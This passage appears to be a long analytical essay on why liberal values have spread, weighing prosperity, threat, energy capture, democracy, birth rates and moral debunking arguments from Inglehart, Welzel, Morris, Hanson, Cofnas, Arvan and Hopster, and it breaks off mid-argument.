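In 1970 Ronald Inglehart asked people in six Western European countries which goals their country should put first. He called people "materialists" if they chose goals such as order and stable prices, and "postmaterialists" if they chose goals such as free speech and more say in government. Among people aged 65 and over, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1. Among those aged 18 to 25, postmaterialists were the larger group.

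Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel tested whether people become more materialist as they age by following the same generations through surveys taken almost every year until 2000. All generations became more materialist when inflation rose, but the effect faded afterwards, and none was more materialist at the end than at the start. As older people died, postmaterialists became more common. The United States went from having about three times as many materialists as postmaterialists to having 2.5 times as many postmaterialists as materialists.

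These surveys show that generations differ, but not that prosperity in childhood caused the difference. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on these values later in life. The state of the economy at the time of the interview did have an effect, and education explained why younger generations scored higher. People keep their education as they age, so education could also explain why the values of Inglehart's generations stayed stable. Inglehart's better argument comes from poor countries that had seen little growth for fifty years, where young and old held much the same values. But schooling has probably spread less in those countries too, so wealth may change values largely by paying for schools.

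Wanting free speech is also not the same as believing that people are morally equal. Inglehart links the two by noting that countries with more postmaterialists tend to be more tolerant of foreigners and gay people, and more willing to accept women as political leaders.

### Why freedom becomes more useful

Welzel argues in *Freedom Rising* (2013) that people come to value freedoms as they gain the means to use them. The right to choose a career is of little use to a woman who has never been to school and will spend her adult life raising children and working the family's land. It matters a great deal to a woman who can expect to go to university, have two children and live to eighty. Welzel assumes that people tend to value what is useful in their circumstances, so support for freedom rises as their options increase, a progression he calls the "utility ladder of freedoms".

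Self-interest explains why someone would want freedom for herself, but not why she would grant it to others. Welzel argues that people more readily respect others' freedom when others respect theirs, and that this mutual respect is more likely when most people in a society have similar opportunities. This helps answer Huemer's objection that past aristocrats were comfortable yet oppressive. They had opportunities that most people lacked, and they had little to gain from extending them.

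Welzel measures what he calls emancipative values with twelve questions from the World Values Survey. As the Quality of Government Institute explains in its description of the index, they cover four areas:

- acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- support for women's equal access to education, jobs and power
- priority for free speech and for people's say in national, local and workplace affairs
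- a preference for raising children to be independent and imaginative rather than obedient

*Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) concentrates on the first area, where opinion has changed fastest. On a scale from 0 to 1, national averages ranged from 0.03 in Bangladesh to 0.80 in Sweden. In 50 societies with surveys at least ten years apart, the average rose by 0.10 over about 17 years. It rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of them and fell by more than 0.05 in only 5. In eleven rich countries surveyed in the first and fifth rounds, almost thirty years apart, it rose by 0.20, while scores in the other three areas rose by 0.10 to 0.18.

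Younger generations were more liberal in every part of the world, although the differences were smallest in the Islamic world, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. In rich countries, people of all ages also became more liberal as they grew older. This fits the claim that conditions matter but counts against the claim that people settle their values in youth.

Alexander and colleagues also divided 85 societies into six generations each and looked at the conditions each generation grew up in. Literacy and urbanisation on their own explained 32% of the differences in support for sexual freedom, and democracy on its own explained 7%. Another 29% could have been due to either. This suggests that living conditions matter more than political institutions, but literacy measures schooling as much as safety.

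Religion complicates the theory further, because longer lives, more education and higher incomes went with support for sexual freedom mostly where religion had also declined. Alexander and colleagues conclude that better opportunities weaken religion, and that this decline weakens traditional rules about sex. China and Vietnam do not fit this pattern, since both are very secular but not very liberal about sex.

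### Whether the surveys measure the same thing everywhere

Political scientists disagree about whether scores on such an index are comparable between countries. If Swedes who accept divorce also want more say in government, but Vietnamese who accept divorce do not, the same score may reflect two different outlooks. Figures from Alexander and colleagues give some grounds for this worry. Support for sexual freedom correlated with the other three parts of the index at only 0.23 to 0.33 among individuals, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 among national averages. The index therefore seems to describe countries better than it describes individuals.

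Its defenders reply that the scores can hardly be meaningless when they are so closely related to other facts about a society. Inglehart (2011) reports, from almost 400 surveys, that the attitudes associated with modernisation are stable features of particular societies and are strongly linked to democracy, civil society and gender equality. This is good evidence that the questions measure something real, but weaker evidence that they measure the same thing in Sweden and Vietnam, because two different outlooks could both be more common in rich democracies.

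### Signs of threat

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain the effect of safety with a comparison to water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea down and takes energy to grow, so it is a disadvantage in safe water.

Buchanan and Powell think that "exclusivist" morality, which favours one's own group and distrusts outsiders, develops in a similar way. People become more exclusivist if they grow up with signs of danger from other groups, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. This has disadvantages too, because people who treat every stranger as an enemy lose opportunities to trade, marry and form alliances. When the signs of danger are missing, people can become more inclusive.

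Huemer points out that humans cannot have evolved to respond to life in a rich society. Buchanan and Powell's account requires only that they evolved to respond to danger from outsiders, which varied from place to place long before anyone was rich. Hunter-gatherers often marry into other groups and fight alongside them, and there is evidence of long-distance trade in the Stone Age. Buchanan and Powell add that their argument would hold even if this flexibility were an accident of evolution, since it requires only that people have it.

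Buchanan and Powell cite a finding by the evolutionary psychologists Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill that people tend to be more xenophobic and authoritarian where infectious disease is common. Such places are often poor as well, so disease may not be the cause. Buchanan and Powell also cite experiments by Henrich and colleagues using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money with a stranger, and neither gets anything if the stranger refuses. People from societies with developed markets made much fairer offers than people from societies with few markets. That result concerns trade more than safety, and it fits Henrich's account of the West just as well.

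Safety makes inclusive morality possible but doesn't guarantee it. Buchanan and Powell trace the culture of honour in the American South to livestock herders who came from places where no police protected their animals. The norms lasted long after the danger had gone, though other researchers attribute southern violence to income inequality instead.

They call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because they think it is widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. It can decline if those conditions worsen, or if people merely believe they have, and politicians sometimes benefit from encouraging that belief. A country can therefore become less tolerant while it is still getting richer. The claim also supports much of the pessimistic view of human nature. If people care about outsiders only when they feel safe, they will care least during wars and famines, when outsiders most need their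 help.

### Energy and the values of whole societies

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris applies a similar idea to roughly the past 20,000 years. He argues that the way a society obtains energy determines which values suit it. In Ranalli's summary of the pattern (*Fueling Value Change*, 2016), people became steadily less tolerant of violence as societies captured more energy per person. Their tolerance of hierarchy rose when they took up farming and fell again when they began to burn fossil fuels.

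According to a LessWrong review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, foragers disapproved of anyone who tried to become rich or powerful, and usually joined forces against him. But the review also attributes to violence perhaps 10% of deaths among foragers, compared with about 5% in a typical farming society and 0.7% today. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, most farming societies thought that slavery was natural, wives should obey their husbands and commoners should obey their kings.

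Morris explains these changes by competition. A farming society that kept the foragers' dislike of hierarchy could not raise as large an army as a neighbouring kingdom. An industrial society that wasted the talents of most of its people would fall behind more equal democracies with educated workers and prosperous consumers. That advantage of equality might disappear if human labour lost its value. Inglehart and Welzel's theory works even if every society prospers, but Morris's requires some societies to lose to others, which makes it a form of group selection in which the source of energy determines which values win.

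The best evidence for this view is that farming societies on different continents, with little or no contact, developed similar hierarchies. A reader of the LessWrong review also mentions that societies that farmed with ploughs, which require more upper-body strength, had more unequal gender roles than those that farmed with hoes.

But three types of society are very few for all of human history, and Morris himself treats trading cities such as classical Athens and medieval Venice as extreme cases among farming societies. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, likes the book but suspects that its data are the weakest of any of Morris's popular works. Slavery also declined in much of medieval Europe long before industrialization. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used fossil fuels and were illiberal, though Morris could reply that both lost. Pitetti (2017),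 in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, reports the classicist Richard Seaford's objection that Morris assumes without argument that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. In Seaford's view, this makes the ideology of modern capitalism look like a law of nature.

Morris sums up his theory by saying that each age gets the thought it needs. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, a response printed in the same book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) replies that a value is not right just because a society accepts it. A farmer who owned slaves thought he was entitled to own them, not just that slavery suited an economy without engines. Even if Morris is correct about why farmers approved of slavery, that farmer could be wrong about his entitlement, however well the belief served his society.

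Korsgaard does not think a value's origin discredits it either. In earlier lectures, printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, she considers Bernard Mandeville's ironic claim that politicians invented virtue to control people. She answers that something can be invented and still be real. Likewise, equality could be a real value even if fossil fuels made it popular.

### Whether income leads to democracy

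Rich countries are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies. Many social scientists took this as evidence that economic growth makes countries democratic, perhaps by changing what their citizens want. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, tested this with a model that has roughly the following form:

dᵢₜ = αdᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + δᵢ + μₜ + uᵢₜ

Here dᵢₜ is how democratic country i is in period t, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is its income per person in the previous period, and γ is the effect of income on democracy. The term μₜ covers whatever affects all countries in period t, and uᵢₜ covers chance. The important term is δᵢ, the country fixed effect, which covers everything about a country that stays the same over time.

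*Income and Democracy* compares the United States with Colombia. The United States is richer and more democratic, but its different history may account for both. Acemoglu and colleagues used country fixed effects (δᵢ) to control for such lasting differences, so that they could test whether a country like Colombia becomes more democratic when its own income rises, relative to the worldwide trend. They found that the link between income and democracy then disappears. They also found no effect when they used only the changes in income that came from outside causes. They think that over the past 500 years some countries took a path on which income and democracy grew together, while others took a path with less of both.

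Other economists think this test is too strict. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to find no significant effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. Fixed effects could hide a slow process. Suppose two countries both grow by 2% a year, and the richer one is more democratic because it became rich a century earlier. The fixed effects absorb their difference in income and μₜ absorbs their shared growth, which leaves nothing from which to estimate γ. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012), in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found that income does affect democracy, but differently in former colonies than elsewhere.

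The dispute matters less for values than for democracy. A dictator with a loyal army can ignore what people want, so growth might make citizens more liberal without changing their government. Alexander and colleagues looked at changes within countries and found that support for sexual freedom rose more where life expectancy, education and income had improved more, but it did not rise more where political rights had expanded. However, their surveys did not follow the same individuals over time, and they accept that their conclusions about causes are partly speculative.

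### Whether values come first

Liberal values might cause democracy and wealth instead of following them. Ruck, Matthews and colleagues (2020), in *The cultural foundations of modern democracies*, found that openness to diversity and confidence in institutions predicted later democracy, even after controlling for income and shared ancestry between countries. Democracy did not predict substantial later changes in these values. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson, in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, extend the argument to economic growth, education and life expectancy.

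Good survey data go back only a few decades, so the researchers had to reconstruct earlier values. In *Cultural Foundations of Modern Democracies*, Ruck assumes that people acquire their values in their formative years. The answers of people who grew up in the 1940s can then indicate a country's values at that time.

The results depend on Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis, that people largely keep the values they form when young. But in the rich countries that Alexander and colleagues studied, people became more liberal as they aged. If someone was intolerant in 1950 but had become more tolerant by 2000, using their answers from 2000 to estimate values in 1950 would make the country look more tolerant than it was, unless the researchers corrected for the change. Liberal values could then seem to have come before democracy when they came with it or after it.

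### What happens when conditions get worse

Sudden hardship is a better test than slow growth, because many other things change during decades of growth. In Inglehart's surveys, people became more materialist when inflation rose. The effect soon passed, which suggests that a short recession does not undo a generation's values. Johnson and Koyama's finding that cold weather made persecution of Jews more likely is the most striking evidence that hardship encourages intolerance. Medieval townspeople lived much closer to starvation than anyone in Inglehart's sample. But a bad harvest may have turned existing hatred into violence without changing anyone's values.

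The collapse of the Soviet Union caused longer-lasting hardship. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were among the countries where living conditions improved least in the surveys that Alexander and colleagues used. People there became more religious and not much more liberal about sex. This fits the theory, but the state had also stopped promoting atheism, so religion might have revived even if the economy had boomed.

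### Rich countries that stay illiberal

Countries with similar incomes can have different values, which suggests that wealth alone is not enough to make people more liberal. Hong Kong is about as rich as Canada, yet in 2020 it was still less accepting of homosexuality than Canada had been in 2000. Inglehart can explain Kuwait by its weak institutions, but that explanation works less well for Hong Kong, where people live longer than almost anywhere else. Alexander and colleagues attribute much of the difference to East Asian traditions. They found that those traditions are linked to low support for sexual freedom but do not slow the rise in that support.

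Values have changed least where governments are least free. Among countries with at least fifteen years of surveys that the watchdog Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free" in 1995, the average score for emancipative values rose only from 0.35 to 0.36. Many of these countries, including China, became much richer during the same period. Critics of Welzel point out that some of his charts show a clear rise in such countries because he estimated values statistically instead of plotting the survey results.

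Research from 2025 and 2026 gives the theory mixed support. Talhelm found that family patterns are converging while opinions diverge, which suggests that modernisation changes how people live more reliably than what they approve of. But Strimling and colleagues found that even societies with very different levels of wealth are changing in the same direction. In 2007 Inglehart found a shift towards self-expression in rich countries but not in poor ones. If poor countries are now changing too, people there may be adopting new values through arguments or foreign influence before their lives become secure.

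Pew's figures on religious restrictions show that governments have also become more repressive in some ways as the world has grown richer. Buchanan and Powell's version of the theory accounts for this better than Inglehart's, because people can feel threatened by migrants or terrorists even when their incomes are rising. But testing it would require independent measurements of how threatened people felt beforehand. Otherwise, one could explain any turn against tolerance by saying that people must have felt threatened.

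## The case that values persist through births and upbringing

A value spreads through differential reproduction when the people who hold it raise more children who keep it than other people do. This can happen without anyone changing their mind or any group defeating or imitating another. Rich, well-educated countries tend to be liberal but have low birth rates, so if children simply kept their parents' values, liberal values should be becoming less common.

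### Births, leavers and converts

Suppose 20 out of 100 people are traditionalists, who have three children per couple, and the other 80 have 1.5 children per couple. The traditionalists then have 30 children and the others have 60. If every child kept its parents' values, the traditionalists' share would rise from 20% to 33% in one generation.

But some children switch groups. Suppose 5% of the others' children, or three people, become traditionalists. If the traditionalists keep 80% of their own children, they number 27 out of 90 in the next generation, or 30%. If they keep only half, they number 18 out of 90, or 20%, the same share as before despite having twice as many children.

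The general formula is

p′ = (pfr + (1 − p)gc) / (pf + (1 − p)g)

where p is the traditionalists' share now and p′ is their share in the next generation. They multiply by f and the others by g. The traditionalists keep a fraction r of their children, and a fraction c of the others' children convert.

If the traditionalists continued to keep 80% of their children, their share would reach 40% after two generations and 48% after three, then level off at about 63% because a fifth of their children would still leave each generation. If they kept half, their share would stay at 20% indefinitely while the whole population shrank by a tenth each generation. A group that wins no converts grows only if f times r is greater than 1, so these traditionalists would have to keep more than two thirds of their children to grow.

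### How much births have shifted opinion

In the United States, people from large families are more likely to oppose abortion and same-sex marriage. Vogl and Freese (2020), in *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, estimated how much this has changed public opinion, using surveys of 12,017 adults between 2004 and 2018. A couple with six children contributes six times as many people to the next generation as a couple with one child. To reverse this effect, Vogl and Freese weighted each person by one divided by the number of children in their family. Across all the surveys, the weighting lowered opposition to allowing abortion for any reason from 57% to 53%, and opposition to same-sex marriage from 41% to 38%. In 2018, family size accounted for 7.9 million of the 54.8 million adults who opposed same-sex marriage.

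People from large families also tend to be more religious and less educated, which explains most of the link. Conservative views on taxes, immigration and guns are less strongly linked to family size, and sometimes the link is reversed. Births therefore seem to favour traditional views of the family more than illiberal values in general. In Europe, however, the pattern extends to overall politics. PsyPost's *Demographic differences in fertility linked to generational shifts in the political landscape* reports that conservatives have more children and grandchildren than liberals in most of the countries surveyed.

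Births also affect world opinion because some countries' populations grow faster than others. In *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026) combined surveys from 78 countries with over 86% of the world's people. They scored support for women's equality in education, work and politics from 0 to 100. Between 1995 and 2022, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5, but the average adult's score rose only from 52.7 to 55.2. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the average adult's score would have reached 57.0.

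Population growth therefore reduced the shift in world opinion by about 1.8 points, less than a quarter of the difference between the two trends. The rest arises because opinion changed less in populous countries than in small ones, which has nothing to do with births.

Akaliyski and colleagues also compared women within the same country and found that those with less egalitarian views had about 0.17 more children on average. They also had their first child about a year and a half earlier, so their children joined the adult population sooner. The difference in family size is small. If half of all women had 2.17 children, the other half had 2, and every child kept its mother's views, the first group's share would rise from 50% to only 52% in a generation. Akaliyski and colleagues did not observe whether children kept their mothers' views, though other research shows that they tend to.

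### Religious groups that keep their children

In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), Eric Kaufmann argued that religious people, and fundamentalists in particular, have more children than others and keep enough of them in the faith to become a growing share of the population. A later assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, finds that he was right about births but mostly wrong about retention. He expected evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Catholics, Mormons and Old Order groups such as the Amish to make the United States more religious. All of these except the Old Order groups have since had fewer children and kept fewer of them. Evangelicals have declined especially among the young, the opposite of what one would expect if births were driving their growth.

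Kaufmann's more cautious argument was that a committed core would remain after the less devout had left. One candidate for this core was the Quiverfull movement, whose members welcome as many children as God sends, but it had only tens of thousands of members in 2010. Even if it doubled every 18 years and the rest of the population stayed the same size, it would make up less than 1% of Americans in 2100.

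The main exceptions are the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, in Israel and the Old Order groups in North America. *Population Growth*, from the Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, reports that Amish families have about five children on average and that typically at least 85% of young people join the church. That leaves more than four Amish adults for every couple. The center's director gave WYSU (2024), a public radio station, higher figures of six to seven children and nearly 90%. The number of Amish church districts grew from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025, doubling about every 19 years. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) puts the population at over 400,000. These are estimates from almanacs, newsletters and local informants, and they leave out groups that drive cars, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile, 2026*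 (2026).

The Amish also seem to be getting better at keeping their children. A reader of *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* quotes an article by Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran, who estimate that 10 to 15% of young Amish now leave, compared with 18 to 24% in the past. Harpending and Cochran think that those least suited to Amish life have been leaving for generations, so the children of those who remain are more inclined to stay. Another reader suggests that the outside world may have become less attractive, which would also explain the decline.

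### Why liberal values have spread anyway

Liberal values have spread even though people who hold them have fewer children, because conversion has added many more supporters than lower birth rates have removed. American opposition to same-sex marriage fell from 58% in 2004 to 25% in 2018, while differences in family size were adding only about three percentage points to it. Vogl and Freese found that opposition fell by similar amounts among people from small and large families. Many people from traditional families must have changed their minds or never shared their parents' view.

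Conversion has been weaker on abortion than on same-sex marriage. Opponents have more children than supporters on both issues, by about the same margin, yet opinion on abortion has been stable for decades. Presumably enough children of abortion opponents became supporters to offset the difference in births.

Similarly, religious people in Europe and the United States have had more children than secular people for centuries, yet the secular share of the population has grown. In France, secularisation in the eighteenth century may have caused the first large fall in births. If having more children were enough to make a view dominant, French secularism would have died out early.

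*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) reviews models that explain how people with few children can have so much influence. A teacher may influence hundreds of children, far more than a parent raises. People who want to become teachers, executives or officials often put off having children while they study and compete for jobs. Those who succeed are more visible than the average parent, so others copy them.

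In one of these models, by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman, parents pass on a taste for education, and educated societies rely more on teachers and less on parents. A preference for small families can then spread through schools faster than it could from parent to child. In another model, small families become common even when natural selection strongly favours large ones, if people learn a lot from their peers and conform only weakly to the old norm. In a third model, which adds contact between communities, less educated communities can pick up the preference from more educated ones.

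These models concern family size, and they assume that high-status people already have fewer children. But they plausibly apply to liberal values too, since educated people tend to hold those values and schools can teach them. The models also suggest that a new norm does not spread in a group whose young people learn little from anyone outside it. The Amish, for example, are exempt from the rule that children must stay in school until they are 16, which protects them from one of the strongest outside influences.

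### When births could catch up

Conversion has to continue every generation, whereas a group with more children keeps its advantage for as long as the difference in births lasts. In the simulations in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014), people inherit a preference for large or small families but can also copy their peers' way of life. At the start, 80% of the population prefers small families. When children nearly always inherit their parents' preference, large families eventually take over. When people have several preferences that affect family size, small families can remain common, but only as long as new ways of life keep appearing that appeal even to the children of large families.

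How soon births could catch up depends partly on how closely children follow their parents. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* describes an early study of the British upper classes that found correlations of only 0.04 to 0.21 between the number of children women had and the number their mothers had had. Kolk and colleagues say that such correlations have grown over time. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that the link has weakened in France. It was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s, after controlling for social and economic differences. Most earlier studies of rich countries found that the link had stayed level or strengthened.

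A reversal is most likely on issues where few people are left to convert. Those who still oppose same-sex marriage are probably harder to persuade than those who have already changed their minds. Family size now has more effect on their numbers, which it had raised by 17% by 2018. If conversion stopped and children kept their parents' views, opposition would slowly rise again. But religious families have shrunk along with secular ones. In many places the religious now have an advantage mainly because secular people have one child or none, so even a modest recovery in secular births would reduce it.

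The worldwide outcome depends more on Africa than on the Amish. Africa's share of the world's population rose from 12.7% in 1995 to 18% in 2022, and Akaliyski and colleagues think future opinion on gender equality may depend heavily on countries south of the Sahara. If Inglehart and Welzel are right, people there will become more liberal as they become richer and more secure. Otherwise, average opinion worldwide could become less liberal even if no country did.

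### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that cultures with more births will eventually replace the dominant one. His argument in *Cultural Network Structure* starts with selection between whole groups, which he says keeps a society's norms useful only if there are enough different cultures, selection among them is strong, each culture changes little, and the environment changes slowly. For most of history, a culture with harmful norms might lose a war or starve. Peace and wealth now let such cultures survive, and there are fewer distinct cultures to select among because people everywhere increasingly copy the same examples. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, in which values keep changing but selection is too weak to remove harmful changes.

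Hanson regards falling birth rates as the clearest sign of drift. Elites around the world admire professional success more than parenthood, and others copy them. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he calculates that if the population halved every two generations, humanity would take about 1,600 years to die out. He thinks it more likely that fertile, insular groups will grow until they replace everyone else. They would need both traits, because a fertile group whose children join the dominant culture only adds to that culture's numbers. *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* quotes his forecast that, before that happens, the world's population and economy will shrink for several centuries, with little innovation.

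*My Culture Posts* dates Hanson's main essay on the subject to April 2024. He was still defending the view in October 2026, when he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt without "mass death and fragmentation".

Some evidence supports him. Simulations by Boyd and colleagues suggest that helpful norms may fail to spread when people copy from too many groups at once. Colleran reports that nobody has found evidence for one possible evolutionary advantage of small families, that they produce richer children who then have more children themselves. She also calls the worldwide fall in births one of the most striking cultural convergences in history.

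But the world does not share a single culture on every subject. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries have moved further apart on tolerance and personal freedom since 1981, so Hanson's claim is more convincing about family size than about liberal values. Drift also does little to explain why values became more liberal. Weak selection might let a society abandon old norms, but it would equally let it become crueller or more hierarchical.

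*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why Hanson would consider it bad if the Amish replaced liberal societies by having more children, since selection would then be working as it should. Hanson replied that people would lose things they value about their own culture, just as Romans who loved Roman culture had reason to regret the rise of Christianity. He added that the fall of a global culture would do widespread damage. The first reply is reasonable, but it relies on the values of the culture he considers maladaptive. Someone who thinks religious freedom is right has a reason to preserve it whether or not it helps people have children, and its disappearance would not show that they had been wrong.

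As a remedy, Hanson proposes that the dominant culture encourage new subcultures that keep most of its values but experiment with marriage and parenting. One of them might have enough children to compete with the traditional groups. He mentions polyamory and home schooling as signs that such experiments are possible, though a reader objects that he gives no evidence that polyamory leads to more births. Hanson himself doubts that the dominant culture is tolerant enough to try.

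His forecast requires today's growth to continue for a very long time. If the Amish population kept doubling every 20 years, it would reach about 13 million in a century and pass the present US population in just under two hundred years. Hanson concedes that many young people leave such groups, so their growth may not last. Critics add that a larger Amish population might split, with some branches becoming liberal. Amish who farm tend to have larger families, but farmland is already becoming less affordable for them. *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* attributes high fertility in such groups to keeping women at home and poorly educated, a practice that may be harder to maintain once families need wages from outside the community. Thirteen million Amish also could not easily live as separately from their neighbours as 400,000 do now.

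## Can the spread of liberal values be explained without their being true?

Competition between groups, growing wealth and differences in birth rates could each change a society's values whether or not the new values are true. Huemer thinks no explanation of this kind accounts for the whole liberal trend, because too many separate practices changed in the same direction. Cofnas offers one that he thinks accounts for them all.

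### Self-interest, empathy and safety

Following the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, Cofnas supposes that long before farming, early humans lived under a dominant male, as chimpanzees do, until weaker men joined forces to stop anyone from ruling them. All the nomadic foragers anthropologists have observed forbid political hierarchy, at least among men, and require hunters to share large game. Most men in a band gain from these rules, since few could hope to be the tyrant.

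Farming brought hierarchy back. Large populations needed leaders, and overthrowing a king who had an army was much harder than restraining a bully in a band of a dozen hunters. But most people still disliked being abused, and they demanded better treatment when they had the chance. Cofnas therefore regards the liberal trend as partly a return to much older norms.

Foragers applied those norms mainly within their own group, so Cofnas also has to explain why people now extend equality to nearly everyone in a society. Part of his answer is that people tend to empathise with those they have close contact with, unless fear or hatred prevents it. Empathy may not be enough to make people adopt a rule, but it can help a rule last. Cofnas cites the philosopher Shaun Nichols, who found that medieval etiquette rules against disgusting behaviour were much more likely than other etiquette rules to survive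 to the present. Seeing someone suffer upsets most people, so rules against cruelty should have a similar advantage.

The rest of Cofnas's explanation is that people became safer. In one set of pre-Columbian skeletons, 13.4% of hunter-gatherers showed signs of violent injury, compared with 2.7% of Incas, Aztecs and Mayas. Cofnas thinks this is probably because their governments were better at keeping the peace, and doubts that people who moved to cities suddenly discovered that murder was wrong. War can also continue when nobody wants it, because each side fears that the other will attack first. A warrior of the Yanomamö, a notoriously violent Amazonian people, told an anthropologist, "We are tired of fighting," but added that the others could not be trusted.

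Cofnas thinks that once people are safe, the violence that remains shocks them more. European governments went from burning criminals in public to hanging them in public, then to hanging them in private, and many eventually abolished the death penalty.

This explanation works well for murder and war, which people could dislike for selfish reasons in any century, but less well for torture and execution. Cofnas concedes that the effect of safety on empathy is hard to test directly. Some of the history also doesn't fit. West Germany abolished the death penalty in 1949, only four years after a war that should have made its people less sensitive to violence.

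### When moral truth is redundant

Cofnas argues that moral truth is redundant if one can fully explain why people hold a moral belief without assuming that the belief is true. Suppose a king teaches that peasants owe him obedience, and the peasants come to believe that he owes them fair treatment. Each belief serves the people who promote it, and which one prevails depends on who has more power. A historian could explain the outcome without deciding who was right.

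Cofnas does not ask whether people would still have held the belief if it had been false, partly because the wrongness of slavery may be a necessary truth, like those of arithmetic. He adds that knowledge does not seem to require passing that test. For example, a woman who drops a letter into a postbox knows it has landed inside, though she would have believed this even if it had caught on the slot.

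Realists can object that empathy is a way of detecting moral truth, so that someone who feels for a slave perceives that slavery is wrong. Cofnas replies that biologists explain empathy by the advantages of caring for relatives and exchanging favours. Eyesight also evolved by natural selection, but it helped people survive because it was accurate, whereas empathy would have helped parents raise their children whether or not suffering is objectively bad.

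Huemer's comparison with mathematics, in which people know truths that cause nothing, offers a possible answer. However, explaining why a shepherd who counts correctly loses fewer sheep requires arithmetic, whereas explaining why a slave runs away doesn't require assuming that slavery is wrong. A realist might reply that some truths don't have to explain events. For example, people seem able to know the principle that simpler explanations are better, although it doesn't cause anything.

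Cofnas's article concludes only that convergence favours neither side, but his doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), argues that people should reject objective moral facts because they are superfluous. He admits that natural explanations of moral beliefs are speculative accounts of how the beliefs could have arisen, but he thinks this is enough. That standard seems too easy to meet, because one can invent a possible natural origin for almost any belief, and moral truth would then be redundant whatever had happened in history. Huemer's argument is about the best explanation, so a rival explanation has to fit the evidence at least as well as his to answer it.

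### Arvan's defence of another kind of realism

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2021) accepts that self-interest pushes societies towards liberalism and that this defeats Huemer's argument, but he denies that it defeats every kind of realism. Huemer believes in moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants. A tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes instead identifies moral truths with truths about what people have reason to do given their own aims, including aims that come from sympathy. If that tradition is right, oppressed people who see that liberal rules would benefit them are responding to what makes those rules correct.

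Arvan describes several theories of this kind. David Gauthier's starts from scarcity. Trade makes everyone richer but also causes harms such as pollution, so a rational person would want rules to limit those harms. Other people will freely accept only fair rules. Arvan's own theory relies on uncertainty. People cannot know what will happen to them or what they will later want, and those who steal or kill often ruin their own lives, so it is prudent to respect others. Each theory predicts convergence and explains how it should come about, which Arvan thinks makes it easier to test than Huemer's.

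Arvan concedes that a king or slaveholder may benefit from oppression all his life, but replies that over generations the oppressed tend to rebel. However, a Virginian planter who died rich in 1790 lost nothing from the Civil War, which began in 1861. Unless he cared about his slaves, it is hard to see how his own aims made slavery wrong for him.

The disagreement is also partly about words. Hopster would call Arvan's view anti-realist, because it makes moral truth depend on human minds. Railton and Luco can avoid this difficulty about the planter, since they tie moral facts to everyone's interests.

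### Hopster's alternative

Hopster questions whether the changes on Huemer's list were independent. Campaigners against slavery, racism and the subordination of women borrowed one another's arguments and tactics. The American Revolution set an example for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together, after a war that had affected most of them. If countries influence one another this much, their agreement is less of a coincidence. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) compares the spread of liberal values to that of neckties, which people in a dozen civilisations now wear, though nobody concludes that ties are objectively correct.

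A realist could point out that scientific beliefs also spread by contact. Most countries learned the age of the Earth from others. Contact reduces the number of independent discoveries, but it does not show that the original conclusion was wrong.

Contact also does not explain why the shared values were liberal. Hopster suggests that industrial societies faced similar problems, such as dealing regularly with people of other ethnic groups, and that liberal norms helped to solve them. He also thinks that people learned from Nazi rule and that the collapse of the Soviet Union helped liberal values to spread. Cofnas takes Hopster to mean that the outcome was partly an accident, and objects that people within every society push for liberal treatment. Cofnas's reading understates Hopster's point about cooperation, but the two do disagree. If Germany had won the war, Cofnas would still expect its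 subjects to push for better treatment in the long run, while Hopster could more easily accept that the world might have converged on other values.

Hopster also explains moral argument without appealing to moral truth. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may feel pressed to change his view of one of them, and Hopster thinks other influences, such as historical experience, determine which one. A person can therefore reject moral realism and still believe that morality improves, as Sauer does.

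### Steady trends and sudden wealth

Robin Hanson tests Huemer's theory against the way rational people should learn. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress*, he argues that such learning should not produce a steady trend. If xₜ is a rational person's estimate of how liberal society ought to be at time t, then

E[xₜ₊₁ | information at t] = xₜ

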